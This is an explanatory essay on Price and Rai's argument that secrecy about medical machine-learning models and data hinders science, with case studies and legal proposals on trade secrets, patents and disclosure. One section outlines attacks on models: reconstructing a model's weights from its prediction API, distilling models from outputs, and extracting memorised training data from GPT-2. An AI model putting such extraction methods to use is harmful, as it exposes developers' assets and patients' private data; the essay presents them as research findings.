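# "Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning": Price and Rai on secrecy and disclosure in medical AI

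## The argument: opaque models can help scientists understand opaque systems

*Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, published in the Iowa Law Review in January 2021, is an essay by two American law professors, W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan and Arti K. Rai of Duke University. It is about machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and most of its examples come from medicine. Price and Rai argue that machine-learning models can help scientists understand complex systems such as human biology, even when neither the models nor the systems are fully understood. They also argue that developers hinder this by keeping their models and data secret.

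Legal scholars had already worried about "black box" algorithms for years, mostly on behalf of the people they affect. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observed that European data-protection law and technical work on explanation both focused almost entirely on models too complex to follow. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argued that government agencies could use such models and still meet legal and public demands for transparency. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, wanted judges to require some explanation when an agency uses machine learning to make a rule or decide a case. Price and Rai call this conversation valuable but incomplete. They write about a different audience, the field expert, who is a scientist or other specialist in the subject being studied rather than a patient, a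 citizen or a doctor who only uses the software.

### What a model learns, and what stays opaque

The essay deals with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that experts have labelled. Suppose radiologists have gone through 100,000 X-rays of human lungs and marked 5,000 of them as showing cancerous tumours. The images and their labels are the training data. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in an image and puts out a guess, the training software compares the guess with the radiologist's label, and the software then nudges the parameters to shrink the error. This goes on until the guesses stop improving. Developers then try the model on images they held back and, in the best case, on images from an entirely new source. (Raw accuracy is a poor yardstick here. A model that answered "no cancer" every time would be right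 about 95,000 of the 100,000 images.)

A machine-learning model can learn to identify tumours without anyone describing what a tumour looks like. In a conventional statistical analysis, a researcher picks a small number of variables, ideally for reasons she can state, and the software works out how much weight each one gets. Machine learning can sift hundreds or thousands of inputs without anyone specifying which ones matter. That makes it attractive in fields where experts don't know which inputs matter, but it also makes the finished model hard to interpret.

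Price and Rai distinguish system opacity, which is how little experts understand a real-world system such as a disease, from tool opacity, which is how little they understand the model they use to study it.

Tool opacity has three sources:

- Complexity: the model combines too many interdependent inputs for anyone to follow, experts included.
- Non-intuitiveness: experts can see a rule or correlation in the model, but it makes no sense to them.
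- Secrecy: the developer deliberately conceals the training data, the code, the training process or the model itself.

Diseases, like machine-learning models, are complex and non-intuitive. Only the model can also be secret, and secrecy is the only one of these three sources of opacity that is purely a choice. Price and Rai aim their proposals at secrecy because a legislature can change what a developer gains by concealment, but it cannot simplify a neural network or the immune system. Requiring disclosure also avoids a dispute among computer scientists over how often simpler models would be less accurate, because it leaves the model unchanged.

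### Breakfast and grapefruit

An example from Price and Rai shows the link between secrecy and science most clearly. In it, a model accurately predicts which patients will respond to a certain drug. A second program, designed to explain the first, indicates that the prediction depends partly on what the patients eat for breakfast. No pharmacologist would have expected this, and one who saw the result would have to decide how to interpret it.

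The link may be chance, since an algorithm that searches enough variables will find some that correlate by coincidence. It may also come from a hidden factor. People of a certain income may tend both to eat a certain breakfast and to take their pills more reliably, in which case the food has no effect. Or the breakfast may matter, as it does here, because grapefruit contains chemicals called furanocoumarins, which block an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. More than 85 drugs are now known to interact with grapefruit, some with serious effects. Researchers discovered the interaction by accident, after using grapefruit juice to mask the taste of alcohol in an experiment.

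If the pharmacologist knows only that breakfast predicts response, she is stuck. With the training data, she can start investigating without a laboratory. She can check whether the link holds in patients the model wasn't trained on. If the records include income, or how regularly patients refilled their prescriptions, she can compare patients who are similar in those respects and see whether the link disappears. She can split "breakfast" into individual foods and find that toast doesn't predict response. She is left with a specific hypothesis, about one fruit and one group of drugs, that is worth an experiment.

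The data cannot prove the hypothesis or rule out a factor that nobody recorded. Price and Rai say that the real test is experimental. But experiments are expensive, and they argue that disclosure is a relatively cheap first filter. They think surprising results need filtering the most, because a surprising correlation is either a discovery or a mistake. They also use this argument to distinguish their position from a general plea for open science.

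### Retinas

Grapefruit is a story about what a model might have found. For something a model did find, Price and Rai turn to photographs of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients and tested them on two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999. They were after heart disease. Along the way the networks turned out to be able to tell men's eyes from women's, with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups. (AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1 is perfect.)

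Ophthalmologists had no idea this was possible. To locate the signal, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce a heat map of the regions they rely on, and had ophthalmologists examine 100 images without telling them which prediction each map belonged to. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This evidence is only suggestive, because the heat maps came from different and weaker networks than the one that scored 0.97.

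Follow-up was slow. In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Clinicians who could not code later replicated it using automated software. Their paper, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reports an AUROC of 0.93 after training on 84,743 images from UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also supplied part of the original data. On 252 photographs from an outside eye clinic, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision, so the fovea probably carries some of the signal as well.

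Other researchers started with features that an eye doctor can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* describes an earlier study of young adults, in which a simple regression on such features reached an AUROC of 0.78. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval disc, and one artery running closer to the fovea. The populations differ, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is only a rough guide to how much of the signal remains unidentified. Clinical questions have followed. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for sex differences in how diabetes damages the eye, using 2,967 images from male and female patients matched for age, ethnicity and severity of disease. Doctors currently ignore sex when they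 diagnose or treat that damage, except in pregnancy.

This is a good but modest example for the essay's argument. A model showed that the eyes differ, and people then found parts of the difference. Nobody has yet learned anything from it about why they differ.

### Knees

The knee study has higher stakes. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or radiologists may be grading the wrong things. The standard scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British populations. Price and Rai knew of the work from a talk by Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and health researcher at Berkeley, whose team published it two days before the essay came out.

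The team trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported, on a scale of 0 to 100, rather than the grades that radiologists gave. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and tested the network on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points when the team compared knees with the same radiologist's grade, and 6.1 points when they compared knees with the same network score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the disparity, while the network's score, based on the same X-rays, accounted for 43%.

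The make-up of the training data mattered a great deal. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the disparity as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The team checked whether the network was predicting pain by inferring each patient's race from the X-ray. The score still predicted pain within racial groups, and they found no sign that it depended on image artifacts or on one recruitment site. They could not identify what in the knee the network was responding to. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the grade for 10%.

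A later study makes that gap more troubling. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) returned to the Osteoarthritis Initiative and trained networks on its knee X-rays, more than 25,000 of them according to Medical Economics (2024). Dartmouth Health, their institution, reports that the networks could "predict" with surprising accuracy whether a patient abstained from refried beans or beer, which a knee cannot reveal. The images evidently contain traces of who the patients were or how the X-rays were taken, and a network will use any trace that improves its predictions. Murphy, in *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, quotes the team: "Deep learning was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing."

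This doesn't refute the pain study, which had checks that a model that predicts beer drinking would presumably fail. But "something is wrong inside these knees" remains a hypothesis until someone identifies what is wrong. The example also supports Price and Rai on openness, since two unconnected teams could draw such different lessons from the same X-rays only because both had access to them.

### A model that learned the wrong thing

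In 2020 several groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to see what they had learned. The method was flawed because the 408 images of lungs with COVID-19 came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 images without it came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two collections, medical or not, would therefore perfectly separate the images with COVID-19 from those without it.

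The networks did very well on held-back images from the same collections, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders and the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the letters between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image.

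If the data had been secret, others could have caught only part of this problem. A hospital with access to a secret model could run it on its own patients and notice that it did badly, but would have had a hard time learning why. Discovering that the lettering differed between sick and healthy patients required looking at the training images, which DeGrave and colleagues could do because all four image collections in their study were public.

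Open data also helped cause the error, which complicates the essay's argument for disclosure. The mismatched images were free and easy to combine, and several groups had combined them. Price and Rai ask developers to disclose the training process along with the data, and this case suggests that disclosing one without the other is of little use. DeGrave and colleagues want researchers to routinely report which hospitals and patients the images came from and how they were processed.

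### Reading a hypothesis out of a model

When Price and Rai wrote, researchers usually learned from a model by studying its predictions and perhaps a heat map. They have since become better at examining the inside of a network. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that specialises in this, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It concerns Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. With an added classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and Goodfire tried to find out what the model was detecting in those fragments.

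The team first used a method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and traced which of these drove the diagnosis. Nine features contributed most, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had tied Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA, not to fragment length. The team then built a separate, small, readable model from 11 measurements of fragment length. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from an independent study. Equivalent small models built on the chemical marks, or on which cells the DNA came from, reached 0.55 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

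This follows the grapefruit story with a real model, except that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis in the laboratory. The training group was 81 people, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the true figure could be close to useless. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may merely correlate with some confounder, which would make it the equivalent of income in the breakfast example. The work is still the best recent support for the essay's first claim, because it shows that a model's internals can yield a hypothesis specific enough to test, but its finding about Alzheimer's needs a much larger study.

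### Is good performance enough?

Price and Rai take seriously the view that medical software shouldn't have to be better understood than drugs are. Scientists have a poor grasp of how many ordinary drugs work, and they often can't specify the exact structure of monoclonal antibodies, which are large proteins that bind to a single target. Doctors prescribe these treatments because trials show that they help.

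Even critics who thought the US Food and Drug Administration too soft on medical algorithms often complained about something other than opacity. Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe, writing in Science in 2019, wanted better evidence of clinical benefit. One of their examples was WAVE, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient's vital signs are about to become unstable. After hospitals introduced it, periods of instability became much shorter. Parikh and colleagues objected that shorter instability may not mean healthier patients. To fix that, a regulator needs a better trial, and nobody has to open the model. (Obermeyer, then, appears on both sides of this debate, which suggests that the two positions are easier to combine than they look.)

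The case for judging tools by their performance is stronger when the alternative is requiring that people understand them. Regulators can check whether a tool works, but they have no comparable test for understanding. The explanations available for complex models are usually statistical approximations produced by a second model. A hospital that insisted on an explanation for reassurance, and so rejected a proven tool, might lose patients the tool would have saved.

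Price and Rai first argue that understanding a model matters even to someone who cares only about performance. A model trained in one place often has to work in another, and much medical training data comes from relatively wealthy and ethnically homogeneous patients, such as those who seek treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre. Knowing which inputs drive a model helps to predict whether it will work in a county hospital. Testing the model there is also reasonable, but a test can miss the model's reliance on irrelevant features. In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray passed through the body, just as well in new hospitals as in old ones. If either is correlated with the disease in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the test without having learned anything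 about lungs.

Their other reply is that basic understanding has spillovers. It benefits many people besides those who produce it, and practical work feeds back into basic science as often as the reverse. A trial showing that a knee algorithm works helps the patients who get the algorithm, but finding out what radiologists have been missing would help everyone with a bad knee, including those whose doctors never buy the product. The performance view can't account for these spillovers, because it concerns whether to approve a given tool, and they lie outside that decision. But the argument also raises a problem for Price and Rai, because the developer has little reason to disclose if the gains go mostly to other people.

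Price and Rai also suggest that the public may trust algorithms more if experts can examine them, though they acknowledge that this is a guess. Price had earlier assumed that patients and doctors don't much care how an algorithm works as long as it does, but they concede in a footnote that he may have been wrong and that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

### Where the argument applies

Price and Rai focus mainly on the life sciences that bear on health. Experts do not understand many systems in human biology, such as Alzheimer's disease, and government already has many ways to influence what health companies do. They think the argument also applies to climate science. Throughout, they assume that developers can disclose data without exposing individual patients, which is a large assumption that they return to only briefly.

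Price and Rai set aside fields where gaming or adversarial attack is a major problem. Gaming means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, as a tax evader might after learning what triggers an audit. An adversarial attack means feeding a model altered inputs to fool it. In national security, their example, these dangers could outweigh anything scientists would learn. The exclusion may be broader than necessary. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) challenges the common assumption that a risk of gaming is enough to make secrecy good for society, and treats the size of that risk as something to establish case by case. Medicine faces these dangers too. Price and Rai cite a warning that clinics could make tiny alterations to scans so that software returns a diagnosis for which insurers pay more. They answer that a clinic bent on fraud has simpler ways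 to inflate a bill.

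## Secrecy about models and data, and how legal scholars would reduce it

A company that has built a medical model can hide five things: the source code of the learning program, its parameters, the training data, the training process and the finished model. Price and Rai think the training data matter most and the learning code least. Google and Facebook give away versions of their learning code, so a small rival can start with good free software, but it can't download 100,000 lung X-rays labeled by radiologists. Someone has to collect the images, clean them and pay for the labels. Large neural networks also benefit more from big datasets than simpler models do.

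Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, observes that transparency proposals tend to ask for a model's variables and the weight given to each, and argues that they must also cover the data. Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, notes that a company may call a model "open" even if it publishes only the trained parameters and withholds the data, code and methods.

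Price and Rai accept that secrecy can give companies a reason to invest and that disclosure can do harm. One example of such harm is a five-sentence letter that the New England Journal of Medicine printed in 1980. It concluded, wrongly and from little data, that patients who took opioids for chronic pain rarely became addicted. Other authors cited it hundreds of times, and it probably contributed to the opioid epidemic. But the letter is an odd example to use in defense of secrecy, because it spread a conclusion without the evidence readers needed to check it.

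### How strong a secret is

Trade secret law protects information that has competitive value because it isn't generally known, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder doesn't have to apply for protection, and it has no expiry date. However, the law forbids only improper ways of getting the secret, such as theft, bribery or breach of confidence. A rival may still invent the same thing independently, or reverse engineer it by buying the product and working out how its maker produced it, so a secret offers little protection if either route is cheap.

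Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, explains why both routes have become so expensive in computing. Companies used to sell software as a file that ran on the customer's machine, and a skilled programmer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Cloud software runs on the company's own computers, where the customer sees only what goes in and what comes out. Training data are safer still, because a finished model doesn't need to store them and few rivals can afford to gather their own. Employees were a third leak, since the law lets them take their general skills to a new job, but a machine that replaces an employee never changes jobs. (The title refers to Willy Wonka's workers, who lived inside his chocolate factory and so had no chance to give away his recipes.)

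### Copying a model through its answers

Some models do leak through their answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online services that returned a confidence value with each prediction. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p:

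ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An outsider chooses the inputs and sees the output p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With n inputs, n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all the weights. For models that can't be solved this way, the outsider can use the answers as labels to train a copy. Price and Rai describe a case in which a few thousand pairs of queries and answers produced a nearly identical copy.

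They doubted that this would work on more complex models, citing a 2016 Wired article. Later developments have weakened that doubt. Developers now routinely train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large language model, R1, and six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the best of the six came close to R1 on some mathematics tests. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

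Medical models may be harder to copy than chatbots, which will answer almost any question from a paying customer and can give answers that are pages long. A diagnostic network returns only a number or a label for each X-ray, and anyone trying to copy it must first obtain the X-rays.

Copying a model's behavior also doesn't reveal the data it was trained on. With a perfect clone of the drug-response model, the pharmacologist in the breakfast example could reproduce the link between breakfast and response, but she still couldn't check whether income explained it. A clone of one of the COVID-19 networks would have repeated the mistake about the lettering.

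Models do sometimes leak parts of their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, some containing names and phone numbers. Leaks like this could seriously harm a patient whose records were in the data, but they give a scientist too little to test a hypothesis. Distillation therefore weakens secrecy as a commercial defence but does little about the problem that concerns Price and Rai, and may even worsen it if developers respond by revealing less.

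### AlphaFold 3

A 2024 dispute over a biology model shows what withholding code achieves when most of the data are public. That May, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* appeared in Nature without the code, although the journal normally expects authors to provide it. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that limited daily predictions and excluded most potential drugs.

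More than 1,000 people signed an open letter objecting that scientists could not properly evaluate the model or build on it. Nature's editors replied that private companies pay for most of the world's research, and that journals should work with them even when they won't release everything. DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and did so that November. Researchers may run the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics have to ask DeepMind for the trained parameters, and nobody may use the model's predictions to train a similar model. DeepMind did not release the training code.

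By then other groups were building their own versions. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released one, Boltz-1, in the same month, with its training code and permission for commercial use. These groups could work from the published outline and from much the same data, because AlphaFold 3 was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures that scientists have built up over decades. This fits Price and Rai's ranking well, because secrecy about the code delayed competitors by months. If DeepMind had owned the structures, competitors would have had to determine a great many of them again in the laboratory to rebuild the model.

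### Should trade secret law protect less?

Fromer argues that trade secrecy now over-protects machine learning. In the past, the limits of trade secrecy ensured that most secrets eventually got out. One study she cites found that the first company in a market kept its head start for about 33 years at the beginning of the twentieth century, but for only 3.4 years in the century's second half. The shorter lead was partly due to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms. A secret that nobody can reverse engineer or rediscover could last forever, and the public would never get the disclosure that a patent requires in exchange for a limited monopoly.

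Fromer considers several ways to weaken trade secret protection. Lawmakers could withdraw it from machine learning, require developers to disclose data and models, or make them license their secrets for a set price. Courts could require developers to do more to keep information secret before protecting it, or even tolerate some hacking. Fromer acknowledges that each of these options has drawbacks, which may outweigh the benefits, and she suggests antitrust law as an alternative.

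Price and Rai share much of her diagnosis but reject changing trade secret law as the remedy. They argue that developers who lost its protection might just hide their information better. A 1970 case shows how the law can substitute for physical concealment. A federal appeals court held that photographing an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from the air was an improper way to learn the company's secrets. Without legal protection, the court reasoned, DuPont would have needed to put a roof over the whole building site.

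Fromer anticipated this reply. She warns that abolishing trade secrecy would not make information freely available, and that companies might spend more on keeping it secret. She thinks this could still do some good, because a dominant company that spends more on security has less money to extend its lead. But this would do little for science, because the data would stay hidden either way.

Price and Rai's reply is strong against proposals to withdraw protection, particularly from a developer whose data never leave its own servers. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose or license, because a company can't lawfully withhold what it has to hand over. They object to such a duty mainly on political grounds. They expect companies to resist a general mandate, so they look for institutions that already have something to offer in return, such as a patent or a payment. They also want less than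 Fromer, who is worried about competition and later innovation across the software industry. They are mostly interested in surprising results that scientists need to check.

### Contracts and privacy

In *Legal Opacity*, a direct response to the essay in the Iowa Law Review's online edition, Tschider (2021) argues that trade secrecy is one of several legal sources of opacity. Contracts can impose confidentiality and restrict who owns or uses data, and privacy law can prevent its release. Together with the technical difficulty of understanding AI, these legal sources form what Tschider calls "a nearly insurmountable barrier". She would limit legal opacity where the patient benefits, where incentives can encourage sharing, or, under some form of protection, where transparency is necessary.

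Contracts and patients' rights complicate Price and Rai's claim that secrecy is purely a developer's choice. A developer that trained its model on a hospital's records may have promised the hospital not to share them, and it can't waive the patients' rights. Contracts can also prohibit conduct that trade secret law deliberately allows. Deepa Varadarajan, a law professor at Georgia State University, describes agreements that forbid reverse engineering or the use of information that was never secret. Companies can enforce these agreements by suing for breach of contract.

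Privacy law also complicates Price and Rai's simplifying assumption that developers can disclose data safely. US federal law generally treats health data as safe to share once they no longer contain any of 18 listed identifiers, such as names, but critics point out that combining the data with other records can sometimes identify patients. The European Union's rules are stricter, so Price and Rai expect developers that used European data to have more trouble meeting a disclosure requirement, which could skew the data that reach scientists.

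Price and Rai's own examples make the assumption seem weaker. A patient's sex alone doesn't identify anyone, but the retinal photographs show that a list of identifiers can't cover information that nobody knows is in the image.

Controlled access is a more realistic option than publication. Price and Rai mention the YODA Project at Yale University, which reviews outside researchers' proposals before letting them work with drug companies' trial data, and forbids using the data commercially or in lawsuits. A similar arrangement could give field experts what they need with much less risk to patients. But it would do little for small developers, whom Price and Rai also hoped to help by opening up the data.

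In a separate article, *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), Tschider is sceptical about explaining individual algorithms, because many keep changing after release and an explanation would soon be out of date. She proposes instead that developers deposit details of their training, processes and systems in a register for third parties to review. Price and Rai want something similar from developers, although Tschider's main concerns are safety and discrimination.

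### Who should see what

The other scholars here address the same question as Price and Rai, though not in reply to them. Villasenor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, defends trade secret protection for algorithms, including ones their owners can't explain. His 2025 testimony gives the example of an employee who tells an AI system to write out the algorithm it has developed, leaves the company without reading the description, and uses it to start a competitor. It would be strange if the law let the employee keep the algorithm just because nobody at the first company understood it.

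Villasenor doesn't want secrecy to be absolute. He says companies shouldn't use it to escape liability, and that courts can let outside experts examine a system under confidentiality orders. When regulators need secret information, he wants them to promise confidentiality and ask for as little as possible, because hackers target government databases. He objects most strongly to detailed disclosure before there is any sign that a system is faulty.

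These safeguards suit lawsuits and inspections, but they would do little for the research that Price and Rai have in mind. A model that detected the grapefruit effect would have no fault to investigate. An expert who learned about the effect under a court order couldn't publish the finding or test it in a laboratory.

Villasenor also fears that broad disclosure rules would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. Price and Rai take seriously the risk that a company in a country without such rules could combine its own secret data with everything its American rivals had to publish. They are less worried that developers would move abroad, since a rule tied to sales in the United States would apply wherever a company was based.

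Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are more suspicious of companies' reasons for secrecy. They treat those who design and use decision-making algorithms as agents who are supposed to serve the public but may serve themselves. A lender might say that it keeps its software secret to stop applicants from gaming it, when it is really hiding bad decisions. They would therefore create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the company could rebut, when a system makes many more errors for one social group than another or when its errors are heavily skewed in one direction.

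They also argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing. It can be partial, come in stages, pass through an intermediary or differ by audience. They think developers can ordinarily reveal the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices without enabling gaming or discouraging innovation. This is compatible with Price and Rai's approach, which allows for disclosure to experts alone. However, a pharmacologist could not run new comparisons on a dataset with only a description of its characteristics.

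Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, doubt that the law can separate good secrets from bad ones. They imagine a music-streaming service that spends millions on an algorithm to match songs to listeners' moods. Secrecy lets the company recover its investment, which benefits everyone who likes the songs. But the same algorithm might quietly steer listeners away from independent artists, or towards songs that cost the company less in royalties. Outsiders can't tell whether it does this until they examine it, and once the algorithm is public, there is no secret left to protect.

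The legal tests for a trade secret don't help distinguish honest companies from those with something shameful to hide, because they establish only that a company values its secrecy. A tax on secrets wouldn't help much either, since companies with something shameful to hide would pay it at least as willingly as honest ones. Judges and regulators can examine secrets in confidence, but they often lack the resources to analyse them properly. Buccafusco and colleagues favour piecemeal limits on secrecy in particular contexts.

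Cofone and Strandburg's presumption partly avoids the paradox, because an outsider with access to decisions and their outcomes can measure errors without examining the model. Surprising scientific results are a harder case, since people outside the company may not know that the model has produced one. A law that required disclosure only for surprising results would depend on the developer to report them. Price and Rai's proposals avoid this problem by requiring disclosure for whole classes of products, such as those that someone wants to patent or have an insurer pay for, whether or not the model has produced a surprising result.

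### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar material) to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

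Unlike some other proposals, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, examines four bills that would make developers publish their safety plans but let them redact trade secrets, and warns that the redactions could defeat the bills' purpose. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Requiring AI Transparency Won't Destroy the Trade Secrets of AI Companies* that transparency and trade secrecy conflict less sharply than this suggests. It points to the European Union's AI Act, which also requires developers of generative models to publish a summary of their training content.

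Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in late December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, partly because xAI had not identified particular datasets or methods that differed enough from its competitors' to count as trade secrets. Describing its secrets more precisely could help a company's case, but it also risks giving more of them away. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

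The summary that AB 2013 requires is far less than Price and Rai want, but even a list of data sources can be useful. For the COVID-19 networks, a list would have shown that the X-rays of sick patients came from one collection and those of healthy patients from another, which is enough to make a radiologist suspicious. However, AB 2013 would not have required that list, because the law covers only generative AI and these networks only classify X-rays.

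## Disclosure through patents and publicly funded data

Patent law is the oldest of the institutions that can offer developers something in return for openness. An inventor explains an invention to the public and gets a temporary right to stop others from using it. Trade secrecy requires no such explanation. In *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al.* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, traced this "bargain" to the Patent Act of 1790. Under the Act, inventors could get a monopoly of up to 14 years if they filed a description precise enough for a skilled worker to make the invention.

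A patent must describe an invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. The detail needed depends on how well people understand the field. An engineer can build a new hinge from a drawing, but Price and Rai argue that complex and non-intuitive inventions should require far more detail. They find that applicants often don't supply it.

Inadequate disclosure in patents partly reflects poor reporting in the underlying science. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), complained in 2014 that scientists often leave out basic elements of an experiment's design, or describe them vaguely to keep an advantage over competitors. Price and Rai cite a 2015 estimate that the US spent about $28 billion a year on irreproducible preclinical research. Much of the irreproducibility came from antibodies and cell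 lines that behave unpredictably. The legal scholar Janet Freilich found that many experiments in patents also lack the usual signs of reproducibility.

### Antibodies and models

Price and Rai also draw their model for reform from antibodies. Living cells make a monoclonal antibody from a DNA sequence, which determines the protein's chain of amino acids. But the cell line and its growing conditions also affect the finished protein, in ways biologists cannot fully predict. A rival who has the sequence but uses other cells may make a different product.

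Price and Rai compare the DNA sequence to a model's learning code, and the cell line to its training data. The same code trained on another hospital's X-rays produces a different model. In both cases, a description of the end product does little to help someone make it. A rival who reads "a network that finds lung tumours with 95% accuracy" learns what the network can do but not how to build it.

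Patent law already has two tools for products like this. An applicant can file a product-by-process claim, which defines the product by how it is made. If a written description isn't enough to let others reproduce a biological material, the applicant may also have to place a sample in a public depository. A federal regulation, 37 C.F.R. 1.802, implements the deposit system. In *Enzo v. Gen-Probe* (2002), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that referring to a public deposit can satisfy the separate duty to describe the invention in writing.

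Price and Rai would extend both tools to machine learning. Under their proposal, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) would require product-by-process claims for at least some kinds of complex model. The developer would describe the training process in detail and deposit the training data and the trained model where the public could get them. For ordinary software that models a well-understood system, developers would still have to disclose only a basic algorithm.

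The analogy supports depositing the model better than it supports depositing the training data. A rival can't copy an antibody without suitable cells, but anyone who has a trained model's file can run it. Depositing the model alone would therefore arguably let a skilled person "make and use" it, which is all that enablement requires. Scientists need the training data to check surprising correlations. That is a good reason to want the data, but it isn't a test that patent examiners currently apply.

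### What a developer would get in return

The proposal's biggest weakness may be that the resulting patents would probably be narrow, a problem Price and Rai mention only in a footnote. A product-by-process claim covers a product made in a particular way, so a competitor who trained a similar network on different X-rays could well fall outside it. The developer would have disclosed its most valuable asset, the labelled data, in exchange for a right that rivals could avoid by collecting their own data. Many developers would sensibly decline the offer and keep everything secret.

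Another difficulty is that US law lets inventors file for patents early in development, and they usually do, but developers keep improving their models as new data come in. A deposit made on the filing date might therefore describe an early version that no hospital ever used.

The USPTO also lacks the power to make binding rules about the core requirements for a patent. Price and Rai think it should still be able, in principle, to adopt a deposit rule, because patent law already provides for this type of disclosure. But the existing deposit rules concern biological material, and a court might not extend them to a collection of X-rays. The USPTO has generally failed to insist on product-by-process claims for complex biological drugs, where the case for them is older and stronger.

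Industry resistance is another obstacle. Price and Rai find some encouragement in ordinary software, where the law came to require patents to disclose a basic algorithm. The law changed because large technology companies, tired of fighting vague patents, kept pressing the USPTO and the courts. But it's hard to name an equally powerful group that would lobby to make medical AI developers publish their training data.

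### Updating a patent's disclosure

Several scholars have proposed ways to deal with inventions that change after filing. In 2016 Fromer suggested that patent holders be required to disclose every commercial version of a patented invention. For a diagnostic model, that would include the versions doctors use. In 2017 Price proposed a duty he called "economic enablement", which would require patent holders to reveal enough for competitors to sell rival products once the patent expired. They would probably do so some time after the patent was granted. For a drug, the disclosure might include manufacturing know-how missing from the original application.

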